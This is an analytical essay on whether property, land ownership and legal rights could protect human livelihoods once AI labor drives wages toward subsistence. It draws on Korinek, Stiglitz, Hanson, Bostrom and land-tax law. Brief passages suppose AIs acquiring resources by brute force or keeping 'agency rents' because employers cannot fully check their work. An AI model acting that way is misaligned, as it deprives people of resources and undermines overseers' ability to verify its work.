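A common reply is that people will always have something to sell. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), argues this from comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. In his example, an hour's appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor, but the computing power that runs the AI doctor could do $2,000 worth of engineering instead. It therefore makes sense to use the AI for engineering and have the human see the patient, even though the AI is the better doctor.

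Barnett accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it protects wages. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade, but the human's gain could be too small to buy food. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds that the terms of a trade can get worse over time. Horses have always had a comparative advantage in something, and engines still destroyed most of their economic value.

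Smith uses the example of horses to show where his argument stops applying. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by a shortage of something people do not use, such as computer chips, but not if the shortage is of energy or land, which people and AI both need. Horses lost out because they took up urban land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. By the same logic, if the land and energy that keep the human doctor alive could support AI work worth more than all her appointments, someone would be willing to pay more for them than she can earn.

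Much therefore depends on which resource is scarcest. Smith thinks it may be chips, since the cost of a chip factory has roughly doubled every four years while energy prices have changed little. Korinek classes chips as reproducible and is certain that the computing power of a $60,000 processor will cost much less within a few years. If he is right, a chip shortage would protect wages only until more chips are built. Smith moves in this direction in his introduction to the 2026 repost, where he writes that the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy". He favors laws that stop data centers from taking too much of either.

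### Living off one's own land

High rents are a cost to tenants and an income to landowners, so they cancel out for someone who owns the land that feeds her. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point about humanity in general. People already own some of the scarce resources and can go on consuming them at any price, as long as they keep them.

To see how this works for one household, suppose its basket requires *n* hectares of land and it owns *T* hectares. A hectare rents for *R* a year, the rest of the basket costs *q*, and the household has other income *y*. It can survive if

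**y + R × (T − n) ≥ q**

If the household owns exactly as much land as it needs, *T* − *n* is zero and the rent disappears from the condition. If it owns more, rising rents make it richer. If it owns none, it cannot meet the condition once *R* exceeds (*y* − *q*)/*n*.

The table gives invented figures for three households. Each needs half a hectare of land, has $12,500 a year from savings and spends $11,800 on everything except land. The entries show how much each household has left at the end of the year.

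| Household | Rent of $400 a hectare | Rent of $4,000 | Rent of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | $500 | −$1,300 | −$49,300 |
| Owns half a hectare | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Owns one hectare and lets half | $900 | $2,700 | $50,700 |

The tenant's savings do not protect her, because they are not tied to what she has to buy. If she holds cash, every rent increase leaves her worse off. Shares in ordinary companies help if dividends keep up with rents, but in Barnett's equation the return on each unit of capital falls while rent rises, so she would have to reinvest heavily just to keep up. Shares in a company that owns farmland would do much better. If the company passes on the full rent from half a hectare, she receives $200 when rent is low and $50,000 when it is high, which is exactly what she owes her landlord. The protection therefore comes from owning a quantity of land, whether or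 not she farms it. A land fund is a less exact match, because rents in her area might rise faster than those on the fund's land.

Owning land directly has the further advantage that the owner doesn't need anyone to hire her. Her labor may be worth nothing to an employer, but she can still use it to grow food. If she could live on her plot without buying or selling anything before AIs took every job, she can still do so afterward, because the same soil and work yield the same food.

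Few people could live without buying anything, though. A modern smallholder buys seed, fertilizer, tools, fuel and medical care, may have to pay for water, and owes property tax in cash. These expenses make up the $11,800 in the table, which is assumed to stay constant. Energy is the weak point, because tractors and pumps need it and making nitrogen fertilizer takes a lot of it. She can also produce some of her own energy with solar panels on her land. Robots might make panels and tools very cheaply, in which case most of what she still has to buy would get cheaper, though medical care and minerals might not.

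The protection also covers a fixed number of people. A plot that feeds one household will not feed those of four children.

Most homeowners have far less than this. The couple with $400,000 in savings own their shelter but would have to buy their food. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the value of an ordinary house comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land is still cheap enough for many households to buy as insurance, though Trammell and Patel also think it might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

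An owner can also give up the protection by selling her land. When rents rise 250-fold, a buyer may offer her a fortune. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted, because they may be less patient than AIs and because AIs could earn more from the land and so would outbid other humans. If she sells and puts the money in a general fund, she is in the same position as the tenant in the table, but with a larger balance, and rents can outgrow that too. They therefore suggest limiting such sales. Energy needs a slightly different arrangement because people use it up. A barrel of oil can be used only once, so they propose permanent rights to a flow of energy, or an income that rises with the price.

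### The physical budget

The Earth receives far more energy from the sun than people currently use. Trammell and Korinek put human energy consumption at less than 0.02% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, while Korinek and Stiglitz put it at about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun. The lower figure is better, because humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts) and about 100,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the surface.

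People need little energy from food, but growing it takes a lot of land because crops convert sunlight so inefficiently. A person who eats 2,300 kilocalories a day uses about 110 watts, so 8.3 billion people need just under one terawatt. A hectare that yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat, close to the world average, stores less than 0.1% of the sunlight falling on it as food. That is enough to feed about 14 people who eat nothing else, or one person per 725 square meters. By this rough calculation, a wheat diet for everyone would take 6 million square kilometers, about 4% of the world's land. Farming and grazing actually occupy about a third, because people also eat meat, oil, fruit and vegetables, and waste a lot of food.

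The planet can feed everyone several times over, but people may not be able to afford the land, because solar farms can use some of the same fields. A solar farm in a sunny place produces around 100 kilowatts per hectare, averaged over day and night. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity sells for about $26,000, while the wheat from the same hectare sells for about $800 at $230 a tonne. Most of the $26,000 now pays for the panels and other equipment. If robots made those nearly free, the solar company could offer much of the money to the landowner instead, and cheaper machines would then make food more expensive. This would not happen until spare sunny land ran out, because competition between solar farms would push down the price of electricity.

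At 100 kilowatts per hectare, solar panels on 2 million square kilometers could supply all the energy people use today. Covering all the land on Earth would supply only about 75 times as much. The factor of 5,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much energy use could grow, since it includes sunlight that falls on the oceans and ignores losses from the panels and the gaps between them.

If energy use grows by 2% a year, it takes more than two centuries to increase 75-fold. If it doubles every 18 months, like the economy in Hanson's example, it takes less than ten years. More efficient machines could let output grow faster than energy use and delay the limit. But Trammell and Korinek's view that resource limits are unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future depends on how fast the economy grows as well as on the supply of sunlight. Much of their survey is about how automation could make growth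 explosive.

In the earlier example of dilution, humans owned half a percent of all wealth after 30 years. Suppose they own that fraction of machines and other capital but no land, divide the income equally and spend all of it on renting land. If land has a weight of 0.2, they can rent 2% of the world's land, or about 360 square meters each, which is half of what a wheat diet requires. If land has a weight of 0.05, they can rent 1,700 square meters each, which is enough as long as the land is fertile. Whether the same human share is enough therefore depends heavily on the weight of natural resources in a future economy, which nobody knows.

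Better technology could reduce the land each person needs. Solar panels turn roughly 20% of sunlight into electricity. If factories could turn even 2% of it into edible food, 30 square meters per person would be enough. Korinek and Stiglitz give a reason to expect such inventions. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income rises, and inventors earn more by making land more productive. In the long run, all technical progress in their model takes this form. Korinek mentions the skyscraper as a past example.

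Such inventions would not necessarily make land cheap. Song finds that the rent on a fixed input can fall to almost nothing as technology gets more output from it, but only when demand for the final product is limited. Demand for food is limited because people can eat only so much, but AIs may have no similar limit on how much computing they want to do. An invention that fits more computing onto a hectare could therefore make them want more hectares.

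### Energy from beyond Earth

The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which leaves an enormous supply in space. Korinek thinks that high land prices may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth, and that people will get better at producing energy, such as through nuclear fusion. But if energy use started at the amount of sunlight now striking the Earth and doubled every 18 months, it would reach the Sun's whole output in less than 50 years.

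We could use less of this energy on Earth than in space, because nearly all of it would end up as heat. Beaming down 60 times as much energy as we use today, or generating that much on Earth by fusion, would warm the planet more than half as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy from space would therefore relieve the pressure on Earth mainly if the machines that use it also moved to space.

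Respect for existing property does not settle who would own these new resources. Beraja and Yuchtman (2026), in *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, studied what happened when inventions made new resources usable. Property rights were usually unclear beforehand, and the innovators often took what they had made valuable. Early radio stations claimed frequencies by broadcasting on them. In 1926 an Illinois court recognized such claims on a first-come basis, and after the Radio Act of 1927 a federal commission gave existing broadcasters valuable licenses for free. Beraja and Yuchtman name space as the next place people will look for resources.

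If AIs reached space first under similar rules, they could acquire most of the solar system's energy without taking anything a human owned. The human share of wealth would fall even further. But if AIs stopped bidding for farmland on Earth once they had moved, food could become cheaper, and people with very small shares of wealth could more easily afford it.

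## Population models: competition from minds that can be copied

Barnett's equation shows what happens to wages and rents if AIs multiply a thousandfold on a fixed amount of land, but not why they would multiply so much or when they would stop. Thomas Malthus addressed the same questions about people in his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population*. He argued that when people have more than they need to live, more of their children survive and the population grows. More workers then share the same land, so each produces less. The population stops growing when the typical family can afford only its own upkeep. In this model, a better plow eventually increases the population without making people richer.

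Korinek and Stiglitz describe Malthusian competition in terms of two technologies, one that turns labor into goods and one that turns goods into future workers. Over the past two centuries, people in rich countries escaped this competition because production grew faster than their needs and they chose to have fewer children. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this luck may not last once digital minds join the competition.

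### Why copying speeds things up

A child needs about two decades of care and schooling before it can earn a living, but a company can copy a trained digital mind as quickly as it can load files onto another computer. The copy starts with all the skills of the original. The number of digital minds can therefore grow as fast as companies build hardware, or faster if each computer can run more of them.

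Suppose a digital mind earns $1,000 a month and costs $100 a month to run, including the hardware. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $900 a month. But each extra copy adds to the supply of labor and lowers the price of that labor, so copying stays profitable until each copy earns only $100 a month. A person who sells the same kind of work has to accept the same price for it. If a digital mind does ten times as much work as a person, the person earns $10 a month.

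Companies would copy digital minds for profit, even if the minds themselves didn't want offspring. If the minds decide for themselves whether to make copies, the ones most inclined to do so will come to outnumber the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his version of this argument. Bostrom thinks the same selection would eventually happen among humans, but much more slowly.

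Moving into space would only postpone the limit. A commenter on the post points out that the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow it.

### Current evidence on speed

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how quickly digital labor is getting cheaper and how much of it the world's chips could supply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and after two years the rate slows to about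 4.7-fold a year.

These rates would cut wages drastically if they applied to whole jobs. Suppose digital minds could do every part of a job that pays $50,000 a year, and running them cost the same at first. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the job would pay less than the couple's $12,000 basket after about seven months. At the slower rate it would take 11 months, compared with four years in Hanson's growth model.

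The cost of doing a whole job probably falls more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions. One reader of the article noted that finished work also requires retries, checking and often a person's approval. Another suspected that AI companies sell at a loss, which would mean their investors are subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

The capacity to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that it grew faster than the chips' raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles every five and a half months, while the human population, growing at a little under 1% a year, takes about 80 years.

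*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027. With today's most capable models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Since agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

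People and companies, not the agents, own the chips, decide how many copies to run and collect what the copies earn. The estimates show how fast new digital minds could appear, but they offer little evidence of how fast wealth might pass to them. Growth may also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. Li and Bye are unsure whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. If there isn't, competition would push the agents' pay down toward their running costs, which is how Malthus's mechanism would begin.

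### Korinek's two populations

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines as two populations that follow the same rules. Economists usually say that people consume and that companies invest in machines. In Korinek's model both populations simply absorb resources, such as food or electricity, and use them to maintain themselves, improve and multiply. Both also supply labor. Each population changes according to

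**next period's population = G(x) × this period's population**

Here *x* is the amount of resources each member absorbs, and *G* converts it into a growth rate. When *x* equals a member's upkeep, *G* is 1 and the population stays the same size. The population grows when *x* is higher and shrinks when it is lower. Machines and people have different growth functions and different upkeep.

Production uses human and machine labor and some fixed resources, such as land, which limit how many people and machines the world can sustain together. Korinek calls the set of largest sustainable combinations the Malthusian frontier. It ranges from humans getting everything except the machines' upkeep to machines getting everything. In between, humans and machines share ownership of the land.

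His simplest example has a single good that feeds both people and machines:

**Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)**

*T* is the amount of land, *L_h* and *L_m* are the numbers of people and machines, and *A_h* and *A_m* are how productive they are. In this example, land's exponent α is 0.5, a person's productivity is 1, and each person and each machine needs one basket a year. There is exactly enough land to feed 1 billion people if there are no machines.

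Without machines, half of output goes to landowners as rent, so an extra worker adds only half a basket to output but eats a whole one. A machine therefore has to be more than twice as productive as a person to add more than it uses. Less productive machines can only reduce the number of people the land supports. Above that threshold, having some machines increases the number, as long as humans receive the land rent. With machines ten times as productive as people, the land can support 2.8 billion people alongside 2.2 billion machines.

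The same land could instead support 10 billion machines and no people. Output would be twice as high as in the case with 2.8 billion people, and machines would use all of it. Korinek uses this extreme case to reject the idea that an economy needs human customers. As he put it in an article from the Darden School of Business, "An economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible." So people can't rely on their role as customers to keep them alive.

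Korinek then returns to the general model with many goods and assumes that machines keep getting more productive. He states that both human wages and the human population tend to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- Humans stay at their own end of the frontier, where machines get only their upkeep.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the things humans consume.
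- AIs need some good that cannot be made without human labor.

The last condition is that a growing AI population would need more and more human work, so people could live on wages. It fails if machines can do every job. The condition about fixed resources fails on Earth for now, because data centers use land and energy that could also help produce food. It might hold later if AIs moved into space and no longer wanted farmland. That leaves the condition about ownership.

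Korinek describes the human end of the frontier in two ways. Humans might own everything, including the machines, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", owning themselves and their wages but no land. Humans in the model can therefore survive without owning AIs.

### How humans might decline

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the competition could unfold. People without skills that are useful in an AI economy lose income first, while skilled programmers and owners of intellectual property that AIs can use do very well. Humanity as a whole gains until the competition for land and energy becomes fierce, and then the human population begins to fall.

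The gap keeps widening because AIs get better at producing things and the hardware that supports each new AI gets cheaper, while a human baby still needs about as much food as ever.

People might survive for a while by needing less. Korinek and Stiglitz mention proposals for drugs that reduce how much energy the body uses, and for uploading people into a simulated world, which would take less energy than keeping them alive biologically.

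They don't expect the decline to require mass starvation. People now choose how many children to have, and they may have too few to replace themselves if they can't afford to give each child the space, education and prospects they want. If each generation were two-thirds the size of the one before, 8.3 billion people would become about 140 million after ten generations, even if everyone who was born met the survival condition throughout their life.

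A decline of this kind may also correct itself. When the population falls, each heir inherits more land, as long as families keep it. At some point a couple can afford the home and schooling they want for two or three children. Families that sold their land would not benefit, because they would have none to pass on. Low birth rates also have many causes besides the price of land, so they might stay low even with more land per person.

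The competitors could also be people. Korinek and Stiglitz consider another scenario, in which the rich buy technology that makes them far more intelligent and productive, and eventually become something like a separate species. The human share of wealth would still look healthy because the new landowners would be human, but everyone else would face the same rents as if AIs had bought the land.

### What happens if humans keep some land

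Korinek's prediction that human numbers tend to zero depends heavily on who receives the land rent. In the example with one good, suppose again that humans own all the land and that machines are ten times as productive as people. Owners add machines until the last one earns just its upkeep of one basket a year. A person does a tenth as much work and so earns a tenth of a basket. Land rent comes to 2.5 billion baskets.

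If machines become 100 times as productive as people, the wage falls to a hundredth of a basket and land rent rises to 25 billion baskets. Nobody could live on wages in either case, but the rent could feed 2.5 billion people in the first case and 25 billion in the second.

Humans don't need to own all the land to survive on rent. The table shows how many people the economy could sustain if humans owned only part of the land and machines spent the rent from the rest on running more machines.

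| Share of land humans own | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 billion | 25 billion | 250 billion |
| 1% | 52 million | 500 million | 5 billion |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 1%, the human population grows as machines improve, even though none of Korinek's three conditions holds. When the human share of land is small, the number of people is roughly proportional to that share multiplied by machine productivity. Humans head for extinction only if their share falls faster than productivity rises. If the share fell by 10% a year while productivity rose by 5%, the number of people the economy could sustain would shrink by about 5.5% a year.

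The 1% row still implies a steep fall in population, though. If the world began with 1 billion people and they were left with 1% of the land when machines were ten times as productive, about 95 out of every 100 people would have to die or leave no descendants before the population stabilized at 52 million.

These figures also rely on the model having only one good, so that better machines produce more food as well as more of everything else. If machines got better only at computing, a landowner's rent would buy more computing but perhaps no more food. In-kind holdings protect her because she could still farm the land herself. In Korinek's example, half the land worked by half as many people yields half as much. So if humans keep 1% of every fixed resource they need, they can support at least 1% as many people as the whole Earth could without machines, or 10 million in the example, even if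 they never trade with an AI.

The extinction result therefore seems to need a further assumption, that the human share of fixed resources shrinks toward zero. Korinek's slides give the result without a proof, so they don't show whether he assumed this or how fast he thought the share would shrink.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), which presents a later version of the model, lists ways for AIs to gain resources. Some, such as brute force, break the assumption that property is honored. Others are lawful, as AIs might own some resources from the start or accumulate them because they are more productive or more patient than people.

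Malthusian competition makes that accumulation harder. Copying keeps the typical digital mind earning only its upkeep, which leaves it nothing to buy land with. The buyers would have to be unusual minds, which might have an ability that others can't copy or get rich before copying drives down pay. Korinek also mentions agency rents in his January slides, meaning extra income that an agent can keep because its employer can't fully check its work. An AI that saved such income and made few copies of itself could keep buying land for centuries, and people who sold to it would give up the claim that keeps them alive.

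### Newcomers who bring their own resources

Copying threatens owners much more directly if every new mind is entitled to a share of existing wealth. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes Bostrom's distinction between new minds that draw on a common pool and new minds whose makers must provide for them. With a common pool, the population is likely to grow until each member has barely enough. This need not happen if makers have to support new minds from their own wealth.

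Suppose a public fund divides $120 million a year equally among 1,000 people, so each receives $120,000. Then one digital mind that costs only $100 a year to run becomes eligible, as does each copy it makes. The number of copies doubles every five and a half months, matching the growth rate Li found for capacity to run agents.

| Time | Digital minds | Yearly payment to each member |
|---|---|---|
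| Start | 1 | $119,880 |
| 4.6 years | 1,024 | $59,289 |
| 6.4 years | 16,384 | $6,903 |
| 9.2 years | 1,048,576 | $114 |

After six and a half years, the payment no longer covers a person's basket. The copies can keep multiplying until there are about 1.2 million members and each gets $100. By then the original 1,000 people together receive $100,000 of the $120 million, even though nobody has broken a rule or taken anyone's property.

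If the rules give the first digital mind one payment and make it support its own copies, it can afford about 1,200 of them, and they will all be poor. Every person still receives $119,880.

Private property already works like the second rule. A new digital mind has no claim on the couple's house or $400,000, however many copies it makes. But a basic income, public health care and other transfers work like the common pool if they are open to everyone who counts as a person. Copying therefore threatens the transfers in the survival condition more than the property income.

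If each digital mind has to cover its own expenses, people don't have to share their income with its copies, but tenants still have to pay the higher rents that the copies cause.

Readers of *Superintelligence 18*, the next post in the series, discussed how to apply such a rule to digital minds. One suggested giving rights to a "citizen unit", which could be a single person or a billion copies descended from the same original. Each unit would have a fixed number of votes and one basic income, and would have to support all its members. Another replied that in a simple market economy, a lineage would normally pay for its own copies anyway.

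The harder problem arises when copies diverge. After some years, a copy may have its own memories and aims, and a good case for leaving its unit and claiming a separate income. But if leaving were easy, making copies would again be a way to draw more from the common pool. The reader who proposed citizen units suggested a yearly quota of new units, tied to economic growth. The quota would protect the payments but keep many digital minds in units they wanted to leave.

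### Comfortable humans and poor digital minds

Bostrom thought that people might do badly even if they lived on income from property. *Superintelligence 18* quotes a passage in which most humans are idle rentiers who "eke out a marginal living on their savings" in a world full of wonderful technology they can't afford. The post calls this possible but not especially likely. It says people with some capital should do quite well unless others steal it or maneuver it away from them, or the human population grows massively. Of these three threats, respected property rights would rule out only theft.

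Hanson came to a similar view in a conversation with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan describes in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Hanson wrote gloomily that the tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots might keep a high average standard of living, but that most creatures recognizably descended from us would live near subsistence. Caplan thought this was good news. In his restatement, humans would go on living well above subsistence, and intelligent machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only their upkeep.

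The two economists agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but that biological humans would be much better off than robots because they would also own land, capital and many robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer in the long run.

Hanson and Caplan differed mainly in whose lives they were describing. Hanson counted the robots, most of whom would be poor, among our descendants. Caplan noted that low pay is no hardship for robots if they have no mental states.

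The slogan fits the human end of Korinek's frontier, where machines earn enough to cover their upkeep and the rent goes to people. But Hanson's claim was about the average human. In the example where machines are 100 times as productive as people, a population of 1 billion would receive 25 baskets each if they owned the land equally, but anyone without land would have only a hundredth of a basket from wages.

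### If human numbers grow too

In Korinek's model, humans who owned all the land would not stay comfortable, because people also multiply whenever they have more than they need to subsist. If 1 billion people had 25 subsistence baskets each, their population could grow to about 25 billion before the typical person was back at subsistence. At 1% growth a year, this would take a little over three centuries.

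People in rich countries have recently had fewer children as their incomes rose, and if that continues, humans could stay comfortable for a very long time. But selection works against this trend. If 1% of people belonged to communities that grew by 3% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, those communities would make up half of humanity after about 155 years, provided their children kept having large families.

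Whether this made everyone poor would again depend on who provided for the children. If each family lived off its own land, the fast-growing families would divide theirs into smaller and smaller plots, while a family that stayed the same size would keep its 25 baskets. If all humans drew equal payments from a common fund, the growth would make them all poorer.

A fund reserved for humans would normally have generations to adjust to population growth. It would have much less time if it also paid brain emulations of people, because an uploaded person could be copied as fast as any other digital mind.

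## Legal analysis: what property rights leave unprotected

In the economic models, a household either owns a piece of land or it doesn't. Lawyers treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, such as the right to occupy a thing, keep others out, collect income from it, sell it and leave it to one's children. *Article 1. Protection of property* (Schabas, 2015) quotes the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lists rights to own, use, dispose of and bequeath possessions but lets governments regulate their use in the general interest and take them for fair compensation. A family can therefore hold undisputed title to its home and still lose the ability to live there.

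### Taxes on land

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), Henry George explained how a state could take the value of land without taking the land. Owners would keep their titles and could still sell or bequeath them, but the state would tax away nearly all the rent.

More than 30 countries have adopted some kind of land value tax, according to *Assessing the Theory and Practice of Land Value Taxation* (Dye and England, 2010). Under the standard form of the tax, an assessor values each plot at its "highest and best use", meaning the most profitable use that zoning and other laws allow, regardless of how the owner uses it. Supporters see this as an advantage. Metro Transit's *2026 land value tax report update* (2026) lists more productive use of vacant and under-developed plots among the outcomes such a tax can encourage. But by this standard, an ordinary home would count as under-developed if servers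 would earn more than residents on the same site.

Suppose the couple with $400,000 live in a city flat with room for 30 server racks. Data center companies would pay $1,000 a year per rack for the site, on top of what they spend on buildings and power, so its rental value is $30,000 a year. An 85% tax on that is $25,500, but the couple have only $4,000 a year left after buying the rest of their basket. They have to sell, as many Native American landowners did when they couldn't pay their taxes. The buyer will owe the same tax, so will pay only for the remaining $4,500 a year. At 4% interest, that is worth $112,500, compared with $750,000 without the tax. After investing the money, the couple can afford $8,500 a year in rent, which won't get them a similar flat anywhere that servers are equally profitable.

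Zoning could prevent this. If the city allows only homes on the site and its rental value is therefore $4,000, the tax is $3,400 and the couple can stay.

People with modest homes on valuable land already have reason to worry about land taxes. The economist Dean Baker imagines replacing a 1% property tax with a 5% land tax that raises the same revenue overall. The tax on a $200,000 house would rise from $2,000 to $5,000 if land made up half its value.

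A common reply is that people who hold broad funds own part of the economy that makes their land so valuable, and will get richer along with it. Suppose the couple's fund returns 10% a year, the rest of the basket stays at $12,000 and the land tax starts at $3,400. The savings they need to stay in their flat forever depend on how fast the tax rises:

| Yearly rise in the tax | Savings needed |
|---|---|
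| 2% | $162,500 |
| 5% | $188,000 |
| 9% | $460,000 |
| 10% or more | no sum is enough |

The reply is therefore right unless the tax grows almost as fast as the fund, which is most likely where land is especially scarce. It is little help to a family whose only asset is its home. The state could share out the tax revenue equally, but each payment would shrink if rapidly copied digital minds also received one.

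If AIs could vote, they might raise a uniform land tax until few humans could afford to stay. Assadi argues that owners avoid expropriation because each fears being next, which gives some reason to doubt this. But the argument is weaker for such a tax than for outright seizure, because an AI company that already uses its land in the most profitable way can pay the tax from its earnings.

AIs might not get the vote. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving them the rights to earn wages, hold any kind of property and make contracts. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), add the right to sue over wrongful injuries, and consider political rights "probably superfluous". Humans could then keep setting taxes, but AIs might still influence tax law, as companies do without voting. Humans without land might also favor the tax, since it could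 pay for their basic income.

Courts would give the couple limited help. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but *Distinguishing Taxes from Takings* (2013) points out that this rule can't cover most taxes, because a state that had to compensate taxpayers would raise no money. European judges have sometimes gone further. In *NKM v Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a 98% tax on part of a dismissed civil servant's severance pay. The judges objected that Hungary had given her no time to adjust, ignored her circumstances, and put an excessive burden on a small group. A land tax that applied to everyone and rose slowly over 20 years would avoid most of these objections.

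Legislators can do more, for example by capping property tax. California's Proposition 13 limits the tax to 1% of the purchase price and lets the assessed value rise by at most 2% a year until the next sale. Dye and England cite Warren Buffett, who paid $2,246 in tax on a $4 million property he had bought in the 1970s but $12,002 on a $2 million one nearby, bought in the 1990s. A cap like this would keep the couple in their flat, but it would also leave less money for transfers. California's property tax revenue fell by more than 45% in the first year. Dye and England prefer a tax credit for people with valuable land and low incomes. A state could also let owners postpone the tax until they die, though their heirs might then have to sell, as many heirs to British estates did to pay death duties.

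### Shares, money and forced sales

The couple's fund holds shares, and companies can issue more. When Anthropic (2026) went public in November, it sold about 1.1 billion new shares to investors and another 313 million to business partners such as Google and Nvidia, all at $83. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so the new shares made up about 8% of it. Someone who had owned 1% of Anthropic before the sale owned about 0.92% afterward. That did not make them poorer, because the company received about $118 billion for the new shares.

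Existing owners lose money if a company sells new shares too cheaply. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, worth $10 each. If it sells another 100 for $10 each, it is worth $2,000 and a share is still worth $10. If it sells them to insiders for $2 each, it is worth $1,200, a share is worth $6, and the original owners have lost 40%. Shareholders can sue directors who do this, but they have to show that the price was unfair. That could be very hard if most of the company's value lay in technology that only AIs understood.

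Ordinary shareholders may also be unable to vote the directors out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another special share lets a trust elect most of the board. Neither share carries any right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". New shares would dilute their votes but not the founders'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that "There Will Be No Dividends". If so, a household could live on these shares only by selling them.

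So far, lack of control does not seem to have hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with extra votes have usually held large stakes, so they lost money when other shareholders did. Anthropic's co-founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still help control the company. If AIs ever held extra votes without owning much of the company, human shareholders would depend on the AIs' goodwill or on the courts.

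Bonds, bank deposits and many pensions are promises to pay money, and a debtor can keep the promise even if inflation makes the money worthless. If the couple lived on a fixed pension of $16,000 and prices rose by 10% a year, the pension would stop covering their $12,000 basket after about three years. Linking the pension to a price index helps only if the index tracks the prices of what they buy. Suppose machine-made goods have a 90% weight in the index and their prices fall by 20%, while food has a 10% weight and its price rises by 50%. The index and the pension both fall by 13%, while the couple's food bill rises by half.

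Governments can also force a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* explains that a government, or sometimes a private company with the necessary legal power, can sue to take property if it pays just compensation. This usually means the market price, which can be too little for someone whose land protects her from rising rents. When land rents for $4,000 a hectare and the interest rate is 4%, the woman whose half hectare feeds her household might have a plot worth $50,000. If rents later rise to $100,000 a hectare, that sum would rent a similar plot for one year. She would be safe if the state had to compensate her with equally fertile land.

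### Air, heat, light and water

A household also needs breathable air, a tolerable temperature, sunlight and often groundwater. Property law protects a landowner's access to these much less reliably than it protects the soil. Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* reprints *United States v. Causby* (1946), about military aircraft that often flew low over a family's 2.8 acres in North Carolina. The Supreme Court held that such flights could amount to taking the land, even though the planes never touched it. But the Court rejected the old idea that a landowner owns the air all the way up.

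Owning land may not protect the sunlight or groundwater a person depends on. In 1959 a Florida court let the Fontainebleau Hotel build a tower that shaded its neighbor's swimming pool, because the neighbor had no legal right to the sun. A Wisconsin court took the opposite view in 1982, in a case about a house with solar panels. In 1904 the Texas Supreme Court decided that a railway could pump 25,000 gallons of groundwater a day for its locomotives, although this dried up a nearby homeowner's well. By the reasoning of the Florida and Texas courts, a solar company could shade a farmer's field, or a data center could drain her well, without trespassing on her land.

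Waste heat could harm everyone at once. Using 330 times as much energy as people use today, all of it from fusion or power stations in space, would warm the planet by very roughly 10°C. Parts of the tropics would become deadly for anyone outdoors. If a thousand companies each used an equal share of the energy, each would cause about a hundredth of a degree of warming, and a victim's family would struggle to prove that any one company had caused the death.

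The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the most valuable arrangement no matter who held the legal right at the start. For example, if a factory's smoke did more harm than good, its neighbors could pay the owner to stop. But the neighbors may not be able to afford this, so who holds the right at the start can determine who lives.

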